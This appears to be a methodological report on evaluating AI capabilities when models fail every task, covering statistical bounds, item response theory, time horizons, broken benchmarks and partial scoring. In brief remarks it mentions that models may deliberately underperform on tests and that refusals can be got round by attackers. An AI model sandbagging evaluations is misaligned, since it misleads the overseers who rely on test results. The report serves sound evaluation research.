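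Many real tasks fall between full reset and full retention, with checkpoints that save some of the progress. When the risk is small, certifying it for a longer campaign takes more failures, and how many more depends on the checkpoints. For a task with four milestones, a campaign 16 times as long requires about twice as many failures under full reset, four times as many with one checkpoint in the middle, and 16 times as many under full retention. To certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

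Checkpoints also affect how testers should divide their attempts. In a long campaign, the agent will almost certainly eventually pass a milestone that stands alone between checkpoints, so failures there provide little reassurance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the most efficient plan divides nearly all attempts equally among the milestones in the stretches that remain hard to complete.

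All of these numbers depend on what the researchers call the transport assumption, which the test does not check. It holds that an agent's measured success rate from a prepared state is at least as high as its success rate at that milestone in deployment, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. This could fail if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if the state it reaches by itself is easier to work from than the one the testers prepared. The researchers also cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates built from milestones can understate the rate of full success. The model also assumes that agents cannot bypass milestones, so the calculation does not cover an agent that finds a way around one.

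A shared cause can break the assumption of independence even if every average success rate is correct. Suppose one target in ten runs outdated software that makes both steps of a two-step attack certain to succeed, and both steps always fail on the other nine. Testers who try each step on fresh targets will measure a 10% success rate for each. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance of completing the attack with one attempt at each step, but the true chance is 10%.

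The low risk in the Gemini example comes from multiplying four small probabilities in this way. If the milestones are independent, the forty failures limit the chance of passing all four in one uninterrupted run to one in 16,600. If a single cause could decide all four, the limit would be 8.8%, the same as for forty failures at the complete task.

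## Estimating ability when every task is failed

The bound from a run of failures applies to one success rate. It does not show how far a model is from succeeding or how two models that took different tests compare. Item response theory addresses both problems by placing test-takers and test questions, or items, on one scale. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory's uses, including scoring people and linking one test to another.

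### The Rasch and two-parameter models

In the Rasch model, the simplest version, each test-taker has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ(θ − b), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model three units below it succeeds about 5% of the time.

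The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item, which sets how steeply success rises with ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

A model one unit below an item's difficulty succeeds 27% of the time if the item's discrimination is 1, and 5% of the time if it is 3.

Testers often estimate ability by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value of θ that would have made the observed results most probable.

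### Why ten failures give no finite ability

Suppose that a model attempts ten items, all with a difficulty of 0, and fails every one. Under the Rasch model, the likelihood of this record is

L(θ) = (1 + e^θ)^(−10)

The probability of failing every task is 0.1% at an ability of 0, 28% at −2, 62% at −3 and 94% at −5. A lower ability always fits the record better, so the likelihood has no maximum. The two-parameter model has the same problem whenever the discriminations are positive.

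Ten failures still rule out high abilities. They limit the success rate to at most 26% at 95% confidence, which corresponds to an ability of at most −1.05 on this scale. The estimate is censored because the data give only an upper bound.

One common fitting method, joint maximum likelihood, estimates abilities and difficulties together. According to *An alternative application of Rasch analysis*, a study of questionnaires for eye patients, this method requires analysts to remove every person and item with only zeros or only ones. In AI testing, that would remove the weakest models and the hardest tasks. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) keeps them by limiting the size of each parameter. But in a model with one ability, an all-zero record pushes the ability estimate to the limit the analyst chose.

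### Remedies and their assumptions

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the model's ability before the test results are known. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution after the test. Analysts report the posterior's mean or its mode, which is its highest point. If the prior is a normal distribution, both are finite even when the model fails every task.

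The table applies two priors to the ten failures. Both are normal distributions centred on 0, so both initially give the model about an even chance of succeeding on each item. They differ only in standard deviation (SD).

| Method | Estimated ability | Success rate at that ability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | no finite value | – |
| Prior with SD 1, posterior mean | −1.71 | 15% |
| Prior with SD 1, posterior mode | −1.63 | 16% |
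| Prior with SD 3, posterior mean | −3.96 | 1.9% |
| Prior with SD 3, posterior mode | −3.28 | 3.6% |
| Warm's weighted likelihood | −3.04 | 4.5% |

The two posterior means imply success rates that differ eightfold, although the test results are identical. Ten more failures would lower the first mean only from −1.71 to −2.21, a much smaller shift than the change of prior caused. A developer who reported either mean without its prior would be presenting what is largely an assumption as a measurement.

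Some priors exclude extreme abilities. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model*, a paper on an assessment of work disability, restricts scores to an interval around zero, on the grounds that scoring places a new person among those used to calibrate the test. That is reasonable for a patient who resembles earlier patients, but an AI model that fails every task may lie well outside the range of the models used for calibration.

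Warm's method does not ask the analyst to choose a prior. It multiplies the likelihood by a weight, which *Item-Weighted Likelihood Method for Measuring Growth in Longitudinal Study* gives as the square root of the test information for the one- and two-parameter models. Information here measures how precisely the items locate a test-taker of a given ability. For n equally difficult Rasch items with s successes, the method gives a success rate of

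(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

This amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the record. Ten failures in ten attempts then give an estimated success rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. The weight is meant to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood, and it does so well when there are many informative items. When every task is failed, the estimate is above zero only because of the added half-success.

The uncertainty can also be large. *Insight orientation scale*, a study of a psychological questionnaire with scores from 0 to 28, lists no maximum-likelihood estimate for a score of 0. Warm's method gives an estimate of −6.53. Its standard error is 1.55, compared with 0.64 for scores in the middle of the range.

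Analysts who have results for many models can instead treat the zeros as censored. The Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958, does this for a quantity that a researcher can observe only above some floor c. Suppose that ability rises in a straight line with x, the logarithm of training compute, and varies around the line with standard deviation s:

ability = α + βx + error

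A model above the floor enters the calculation with its measured ability. A model at the floor enters only with the probability of being there,

Φ((c − α − βx) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the line predicts an ability two standard deviations above the floor, a zero has a probability of 2.3% and counts strongly against the line. If it predicts one or three standard deviations below the floor, the probabilities are 84% and 99.9%, so a zero hardly helps to choose between the two.

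The Tobit model assumes that errors are normal with a constant spread and that the line continues below the floor. People who expect a barrier or a sudden jump reject the second assumption, so a Tobit analysis cannot settle their dispute with those who expect steady progress. Pass/fail attempts also lack a sharp floor, since a weak model occasionally succeeds and a stronger one can fail ten times. Using the likelihood of the individual attempts handles this better, provided that the analyst accepts a bound on ability rather than a single estimate.

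Another option is to use results on some tasks to inform the estimates for others. AISI's *HiBayES* does this with hierarchical Bayesian models, which group repeated attempts by task and tasks by wider domain. AISI reports that the method could handle tasks that AI models always or never solved in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose agents. The method assumes that never-solved tasks resemble the others in their group. If every task in the test has a score of zero, there are no successes to draw on, so the prior again determines the estimate.

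### Tasks that no model has solved

The same problem arises for an item that every model has failed. The likelihood of the data keeps rising as the item's assumed difficulty increases, so the data give only a lower bound on its difficulty. If a model of known ability fails an item ten times, and the item has a discrimination of 1, its difficulty is at least 1.05 units above the model's ability, at 95% confidence. The true gap could be 2 units, in which case the model would succeed about once in eight attempts, or 11 units, in which case it would succeed about once in 60,000. A faulty task that is impossible to complete would produce the same record.

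Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, met this case when they linked difficulty to human working time. They fitted a two-parameter model to the results of many AI systems on several benchmarks, although only 51% of the model–task pairs had results. For METR's tasks, which come with human completion times h, they then fitted a straight line:

log(h) = slope × b + intercept

The line accounted for 81% of the variation in log time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. This made it possible to estimate the human time for other tasks from AI results alone. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded human time.

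That result covers only the Cybench challenges that at least one model solved. Liu and colleagues excluded the rest because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. Their priors would have produced finite estimates anyway, so leaving those challenges out was the more honest choice. But the method therefore doesn't estimate how far models are from solving the tasks that matter most for forecasting the first success.

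One could also use the line in reverse, to infer an unsolved task's difficulty from the time it takes humans. A ten-hour task would be about 2.8 units harder than a one-hour task. Converting that difference into a success rate also requires the task's discrimination, which cannot be estimated from a task with no successes. Liu and colleagues report a discrimination of 1.10 for GDPval, a benchmark of occupational tasks, and 3.92 for METR's tasks. If a model succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, it would complete the ten-hour task about 4% of the time with a discrimination of 1.10, and about once in 60,000 attempts with 3.92.

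They also count a model as successful on a METR task only if at least half of its runs succeeded, so a model that completes a task in a quarter of its runs gets the same zero as one that never completes it.

Human times can be censored too. If a specialist gives up on a task after six hours, we can infer that the task takes that person more than six hours. In a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says it excludes these failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It adds that including them as lower bounds would lengthen its task times.

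### Time horizons when a model fails the long tasks

METR's time horizons come from a close relative of the two-parameter model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses the logarithm of human time t as the difficulty, so the researchers need to estimate only a horizon h and a slope β for each AI model:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Task difficulties come from people, so a task that no AI model has solved still has a place on the scale. But an AI model that fails every task has no finite horizon, because the fit keeps improving as h falls towards zero.

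*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that GPT-3 scored zero on every task in two of the paper's three test sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, whose tasks take people from about a minute to 30 hours. GPT-2 could not run in the agent software, so the researchers assumed it would also have scored zero. They could measure both models because they had written 66 much shorter tasks, which take people 1 to 30 seconds. They estimated GPT-2's horizon at two seconds.

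Even that estimate is rough, because the formula ignores the 25% chance of guessing correctly on some of the short tasks, which are multiple-choice questions. METR accepts this kind of imprecision because whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds hardly affects the long-run trend. A developer deciding about one particular model cannot rely on that argument.

When a model passes the short tasks and fails the long ones, the horizon is usually finite. But if it completes every task of up to 15 minutes and fails every task of an hour or more, the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, and in the limit any horizon between 15 minutes and an hour fits equally well. Only tasks between those lengths could narrow the range.

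Failures on long tasks lower the estimate most when the curve predicts success on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks in the one-to-two-hour range, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post that criticises the method, attributes this to the model scoring zero on tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Because each range contains few tasks, a handful of faulty or unusual ones can have a large effect.

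### The same problem at the ceiling

A model that completes every task also has no finite horizon, because the fit keeps improving as h rises. In September 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The choice of curve affects the estimate more when a model is close to the ceiling. METR (2026) showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. When METR changed the model's record to show no failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes and refitted the curve, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the record was now better. The failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it predicted more success on very long tasks. The test had no tasks longer than 30 hours against which to check either curve's predictions.

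METR had also found a mistake in its fitting method. A penalty on steep slopes lowered the estimated horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, but made little difference to models in the middle of the range. Removing the penalty reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI kept its measurements below the ceiling by limiting each attempt at a task to 2.5 million tokens. AISI wrote that without this cap, success rates were so high that time horizons "become impossible to calculate". Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so the upper error bar on its time horizon was very high.

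The cap makes models comparable over time, but it also changes what the horizon measures. AISI says its figures understate what models can do, and it allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks. GPT-5.5 failed at least one attempt at one of the six longest tasks under the cap, but solved that task on every attempt without it. A low score under a token limit is therefore weak evidence of inability, and anyone who cites a zero in a safety argument should state the limit.

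Changing the metric does not avoid the problem. In a July 2026 review of alternatives, METR considers measuring how much a model must spend to reach a target score. That cost has no finite value for a model that never reaches the target.

### Reporting a result at the floor

*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), a paper on educational measurement, advises testers to flag maximum-likelihood estimates at either end of the scale and not to report them as ability levels. In its example, 298 of 1,000 people answered every question on a short, easy test correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimated mastery was 0.67 by the posterior mean, 0.75 by the posterior mode and 1 by maximum likelihood. The usual standard error would have suggested almost perfect precision for these people, even though the test gave the least information about them.

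For an AI model that fails every task, the equivalent is to report a bound with its conditions, such as "ability below −1.05 at 95% confidence, from ten attempts at items of difficulty 0, with 2.5 million tokens each". Testers who use a prior should state it and show the result under at least one other plausible prior. On a graph of progress, a downward arrow from the bound would be more accurate than a point.

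To bound the time horizon, testers must also assume a value for the slope β. When a model fails ten one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is below 21 minutes if β is 1, but below 7 minutes if β is 0.5. Testers can't estimate the slope from the failures, so they have to take it from other models. METR found some support for doing so, because a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than separate slopes did.

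### Adding easier items

None of these reporting choices adds information about the model. On multiple-choice tests, testers can get more information from the same questions by recording the probability the model gave the correct option, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) does. A model that gives the correct option 10% on each of ten items, all of difficulty 0, has a finite estimated ability of −2.2, even if it gets every item wrong. But this probability can rise without any gain in knowledge, as the dispute over the Brier score showed. Long agent tasks also have no single correct option whose probability could be recorded.

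Adding easier items is the more general remedy. In the Rasch model, the information an item gives about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the AI's chance of success. This is 0.25 for an item that the AI completes half the time and about 0.01 for one that it completes 1% of the time, so it takes about 25 of the harder items to give as much information as one of the easier ones.

Adding tasks at the right difficulty can make ability estimates more precise, as METR found with highly capable models. When METR (2026) revised its task collection, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. When a model fails every task, testers instead need progressively easier tasks, until the model succeeds at some of them.

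The easier tasks must draw on the same ability as the hard one. If the hard task also requires a skill that none of the easier ones test, a model may improve steadily on the easier tasks and still fail the hard one. Testers can also use results on the easier tasks to estimate only the model's ability, not the difficulty of the unsolved task. To estimate that difficulty, they need someone who sometimes completes the task, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

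## Zeros caused by the test instead of the model

Estimating a model's ability from its test results requires assuming that the model caused each recorded failure. Auditors of published tests have found many failures that the model did not cause. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-marked answers to physics benchmarks, sorts apparent failures, all of which score zero, by cause. Only a model error, in which the problem is sound and the model's answer is wrong, is evidence of inability. In a grader error, the answer is right but the marking program rejects it, often because the model wrote the formula in a different but equivalent form. In a benchmark error, the problem or its official solution is defective.

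In tests of agents, a model can also score zero because it refuses the task, the software around it breaks, or the run ends before the model has finished.

### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and discarding the flawed ones.

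OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 re-examination of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

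In one problem, the hidden tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report doesn't mention. A model that fixes the bug but chooses another name fails. In another problem, the original programmers fixed three bugs at once. The tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that o3 struggled with. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the others were sound.

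The score on a broken task can also rise above zero without any improvement in the ability being tested. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Anyone comparing GPT-5.2 with an earlier model could have mistaken this success for a new ability.

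FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, had similar problems. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random subsample found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, after correcting 135 problems and removing 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had contained errors.

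Expert review before publication, and even a second review of a sample, can miss most of a benchmark's faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Mathematics had the lowest rate, 13.2%, and safety and alignment the highest, 42.2%. The mathematics rate is far below Epoch's 42% for FrontierMath, so the automated audit may have missed many errors in mathematics tasks, although FrontierMath could also be unusual.

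### Why faults collect among unsolved tasks

Much of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that a share f of the tasks is broken, so that no correct answer can pass, and that a model solves a share s of the sound ones. The share of its failures that are due to broken tasks is then

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s))

With one task in ten broken, this gives:

| Sound tasks solved | All tasks failed | Share of failures due to broken tasks |
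|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 55% | 18% |
| 80% | 28% | 36% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 92% |

The number of broken tasks is the same in every row. As the model improves, it solves more of the sound tasks, so broken tasks make up a larger share of its failures.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), language models judged whether the tests for 2,001 coding tasks would reject correct work. They flagged the tests for 74% of the tasks that a base model never solved, but for only 20% of those it sometimes solved. The difference remained when the researchers gave the base model more attempts.

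The researchers also repaired some tasks by stating the missing requirement. The model then solved those tasks in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same on retesting. The added information could have given the model a hint that explains some of the gain, but a sound task would have included it anyway.

Benchmark makers can cause the same concentration by keeping only the items that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 41% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition test made this way. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-level question set Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 7 to 10 points overall but 30 to 40 points on the items with a faulty question or answer.

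Difficulty alone may have less effect on whether a problem contains errors. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems (38%) in FrontierMath's hardest tier, compared with 43% in the easier tiers.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states this pattern as a rule for people who build tests. With frontier models, it says, a 0% pass rate over many attempts is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) likewise advises readers to treat zeros over many trials as a warning of a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable. It relies on Anthropic's post for much of its material on agents, so it is hardly independent evidence, and neither text gives data on how often the rule is right.

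The rule makes most sense for a task that resembles others the model can do. If the model solves 95% of the sound tasks in a set, a task it never solves is probably broken. If it solves none of them, its failures don't help show which tasks are broken, and the best guess for the chance that any one is broken is the base rate, 10% in the table. El Filali and Bedar also repeat advice from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, to write benchmarks so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better. Models should be expected to fail such a benchmark even if every task is sound.

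Tests for dangerous capabilities are often closer to Press's kind of benchmark than to the everyday product tests that Anthropic had in mind. A zero on such a test is a good reason to inspect the task, but not enough to presume that it is broken.

### Refusals, faulty software and short budgets

A model trained not to assist with cyberattacks may decline to attempt one, and many tests record that as a failure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that AISI's researchers found refusals had led them to underestimate models on a cybersecurity test. In some runs the model ended the attempt abruptly, and in others it stopped engaging with the task. Such a zero may be evidence that a safeguard works, but it doesn't support an inability argument, because the model may still be able to do the task for an attacker who gets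 round the safeguard.

The harness is the software that sets up the task, runs the agent and marks the result, so a fault in it can affect every task at once. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that were missing from the default set-up. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, although a better model might have worked around some of these errors.

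Other faults produce no error message. El Filali and Bedar describe a server that cuts off the end of an overlong prompt, so the question never reaches the model. A model can also do badly because the tester formatted the prompt differently from the model's training data. Files left over from one run can spoil the next.

A run can also end too early. FrontierMath stops a run at one million tokens, and a model that has not submitted an answer by then scores zero. Epoch reduces this risk by forcing the model to submit once it reaches 660,000 tokens. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of simulated cyberattacks in which each doubling of the number of tokens, up to 50 million, improved performance by roughly the same amount. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens would have hidden much of such a gain.

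A model might also underperform deliberately, and its score would then look the same as one caused by inability.

### Cases where transcripts changed the conclusion

A transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its commands and the results. Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to check τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent must follow a written policy while handling requests from a simulated airline customer. They began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded and more capable agents failed more often. The second pattern can point to a flaw in the task, since a better agent should not do worse on a sound one.

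Twenty-five of the 50 tasks had faults. In several, the answer key required a cancellation that the policy prohibited, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. In another, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

When the researchers excluded the 25 tasks, the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. This increase is weak evidence of what they call hidden capability. The two averages imply that agents had completed the excluded tasks in all five attempts less than 2% of the time, and removing half of the tasks would double the average whenever scores on them were that close to zero, whether or not the tasks were broken. The manual check of each task is better evidence. To show that the agents could do the tasks, the researchers would have had to repair the tasks and run the agents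 again.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher there then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved random processes nobody could reproduce exactly. After the company fixed these problems and used less restrictive scaffolding, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not separate the effects of these two changes, but in either case the original failures were weak evidence of what the model could do.

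METR also found misconfigured tasks in its time-horizon tests. Agents were told to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass, so those that stopped at the stated score failed.

### Checks and what they leave open

1. Run a reference solution, a known correct answer, through the grader. If it passes, the task is solvable and the grader accepts at least one correct answer. It may still reject others. The programmers behind SWE-bench's projects wrote the tests to accompany their own fixes, so reference solutions existed from the start, and most of the audited problems were flawed all the same.

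2. Ask a person to complete the task with only the instructions and tools that the model gets. Success suggests that the description is sufficient, although an expert may unknowingly fill a gap from experience. Failure is harder to interpret, since the person may have run out of time or lacked the skill. Nor does a human success show that the software worked properly during the model's own runs.

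3. Read the transcripts and record why each attempt failed. This can separate a wrong answer from a rejected right one, but not show how far the model would have got without the obstacle. Readers also disagree. On τ-Bench Airline, a team at Amazon agreed with Kirgis and colleagues about 41 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, caught nearly all of the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones, and about a third of GPT-5's flags were wrong.

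4. Count refusals separately. The count shows how many attempts actually tested the ability. It does not show whether the model would have succeeded if it had tried, which requires a version of the model that does not refuse. A model that quietly stops trying can also be hard to tell from one that is stuck.

5. Repeat some runs with a much larger budget. If the score remains zero, an early stop becomes a less likely explanation, but the result does not cover still larger budgets. More tokens also cannot help with a task that has no acceptable answer.

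None of these checks rules out deliberate underperformance.

Auditors can disagree even after a thorough review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

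Once testers have identified invalid attempts, they should exclude them and recalculate the upper bound on the model's success rate. If a model fails ten times, but three of the failures were refusals and one was a server crash, only six failures are evidence about its ability. The upper bound at 95% confidence then rises from 26% to 39%.

Testers should also decide before the test what makes an attempt invalid, and examine successes as well as failures. If they inspect only the failures, they will correct faults that lower the score but miss those that raise it. In the study of coding tasks, 26.1% of the distinct solutions that passed were wrong under the researchers' conservative rule.

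## Scoring steps and partial success

After testers repair broken tasks and remove invalid attempts, a model may still fail every remaining attempt. These failures can differ greatly. One run may stop at the first command, while another stops just short of the goal. Testers can record this difference in at least five ways, and their choice affects which agents look similar.

### Five designs on one invented task

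Suppose an agent must steal a file from a simulated company network in six steps, and failing any step ends the run. The table gives two hypothetical agents' chances of completing each step if they have completed all the earlier ones.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the file server | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Identify the software it runs | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Log in as an ordinary user | 50% | 50% |
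| 4. Recover a 12-part administrator key | 10% | 10% |
| 5. Locate the file | 80% | 10% |
| 6. Copy it without raising an alarm | 90% | 10% |

Agent A completes the whole task in 2.6% of unaided runs, and Agent B in 0.04%. In a test of ten runs, A would score zero about three-quarters of the time, and B almost every time.

The simplest partial score counts the steps an agent completes in an unaided run. Weighted checkpoints also use unaided runs, but some steps earn more points than others. Here step 1 earns one point, step 2 earns two, and so on up to six for the last step, for a total of 21.

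Testers can instead start the agent from prepared milestones. For example, they can set up the network as if the agent had already recovered the key, then measure how often it locates the file. A continuous score measures how well the agent did within a step, such as how many of the key's 12 parts it recovered. In the last design, a human expert helps the agent when it gets stuck, and the testers record how much help it needed, measured here in bits, a unit of information.

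| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Full success in unaided runs | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| Average steps completed, out of 6 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Weighted checkpoints | 18.4% | 17.1% |
| Expected passes in ten starts at step 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Parts of the key recovered in failed tries at step 4 (assumed) | 9 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Expert help needed | 13 bits | 25 bits |

A's rate of full success is 72 times B's, but their step counts are almost the same. The agents' chances of success differ only at steps 5 and 6, which fewer than 4% of unaided runs reach. Giving the later steps more weight barely helps, because it doesn't add observations of them.

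With prepared milestones, the difference shows up after a handful of runs. But somebody has to build the starting states, and ten attempts at each of six steps makes 60 step attempts, about twice as many as in ten unaided runs. The continuous score also shows that A comes much closer than B when it fails at step 4, which none of the pass/fail measures can detect. A may therefore be nearer to passing that step more often, provided that the parts of the key are about equally hard to recover.

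### Checkpoints in two benchmarks

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints to score agents that operate a Mac. It includes 140 tasks that involve more than one application. Each of these has two to seven checkpoints, and the agent's score is the share it passes. One task is to create a calendar and add three events. A program checks for the calendar and for each event, so an agent that creates the calendar but adds only two of the events scores 0.75.

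Two versions of UI-TARS, a model built to operate computers through the screen, each completed two of these 140 tasks (1.4%), but the version with 72 billion parameters scored 12.9% on checkpoints and the version with 7 billion scored 8.9%. The tasks have 4.1 checkpoints on average, so the gap corresponds to about 23 checkpoints. This is somewhat weaker evidence of a difference between the models than that number suggests, because the 140 tasks are variants of only 35 originals.

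Some checkpoints reward an agent for leaving things alone, such as files it had no reason to touch. Two InternVL3.5 models could not write commands in the format required by OpenClaw, one of the agent frameworks in the study. Their runs averaged one step and they completed no tasks, yet both scored 4.9%.

An agent that does nothing therefore scores about 5%. Subtracting this leaves 8.0 points for the larger UI-TARS model and 4.0 for the smaller one, which doubles the larger model's relative lead. This correction is rough because an active agent can lose the credit for untouched files by damaging them. On a framework where the smaller InternVL3.5 model could act, it scored 5.4% without completing a task, hardly more than it got for doing nothing.

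A partial score also depends on the rule for combining checks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduced KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent searches the web and then produces a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Each checkpoint contains several smaller checks, and the paper reports three partial scores alongside full success. Suppose a task has three checkpoints, and an agent passes 2 of 2 checks in the first, 3 of 4 in the second and 2 of 10 in the third.

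| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | all 16 checks must pass | 0% |
| Checkpoints passed in full | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Average share of each checkpoint | (2/2 + 3/4 + 2/10) / 3 | 65% |
| Share of all checks | 7 of 16 | 44% |

Giving partial credit for checkpoints can reverse a ranking. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed any task. GPT-5.5, which had only a text description of each web page, passed 20.6% of checkpoints in full, compared with 16.7% for Opus, which also had screenshots. But Opus was slightly ahead on the average share of each checkpoint completed, at 42.5% to 41.9%.

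Partial scores also let the researchers see an effect of elicitation. When they gave Opus screenshots as well as the text, the share of all checks it passed rose from 13.6% to 39.1%, while its success rate stayed at zero.

But an agent could earn a high partial score and still be far from finishing the work. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser, scored 64.7% on individual checks but completed only 2.7% of the tasks. One of its slide decks passed 59% of the checks, although Gill and colleagues considered it practically unusable because of its layout. The strictest of the three partial scores reflected the deck's quality better, since only 14% of the deck's checkpoints passed in full.

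Grading also introduces errors. Many of the checks in KNOWS rely on a language model's judgement, and in a sample of 100 decisions, the automatic verdicts matched an expert's in 82.

### Multiplying milestone success rates

Unlike a share of checkpoints, results from prepared milestones can yield an estimate of the end-to-end success rate. Phuong and colleagues used them this way in their tests of Gemini models, and Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, examined the method. In their simplified version, a task has n milestones that an agent must pass in a fixed order, and

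P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone from a state in which the agent has already passed the first. Testers estimate each factor separately and multiply the results. For Agent A, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 2.6%.

The advantage is lower variance, meaning that the estimate changes less from one test to the next. If testers make N unaided attempts at a task with success rate p, the variance of the observed rate is

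p(1 − p) / N = (p² / N) × (1/p − 1)

If they instead make N attempts at each milestone, with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the variance of the product is approximately

(p² / N) × [(1/p₁ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)]

Højmark and colleagues prove that the bracket in the second formula is never larger than the one in the first. The second formula omits terms that are small when N is large, but the inequality holds even with those terms included.

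For Agent A, the brackets are 37.6 for unaided attempts and 10.7 for milestones, so the variance is about 3.5 times lower with milestones. For Agent B, they are about 2,777 and 28, so it is almost 100 times lower. The benefit is greatest when success is rare because unaided runs seldom reach the later steps. Out of 100 unaided runs, about four would attempt step 5, whereas a milestone test includes 100 attempts at it.

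This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the milestone test makes about twice as many step attempts in total. With equal numbers of step attempts, the variance would be about 1.8 times lower for A and 50 times lower for B.

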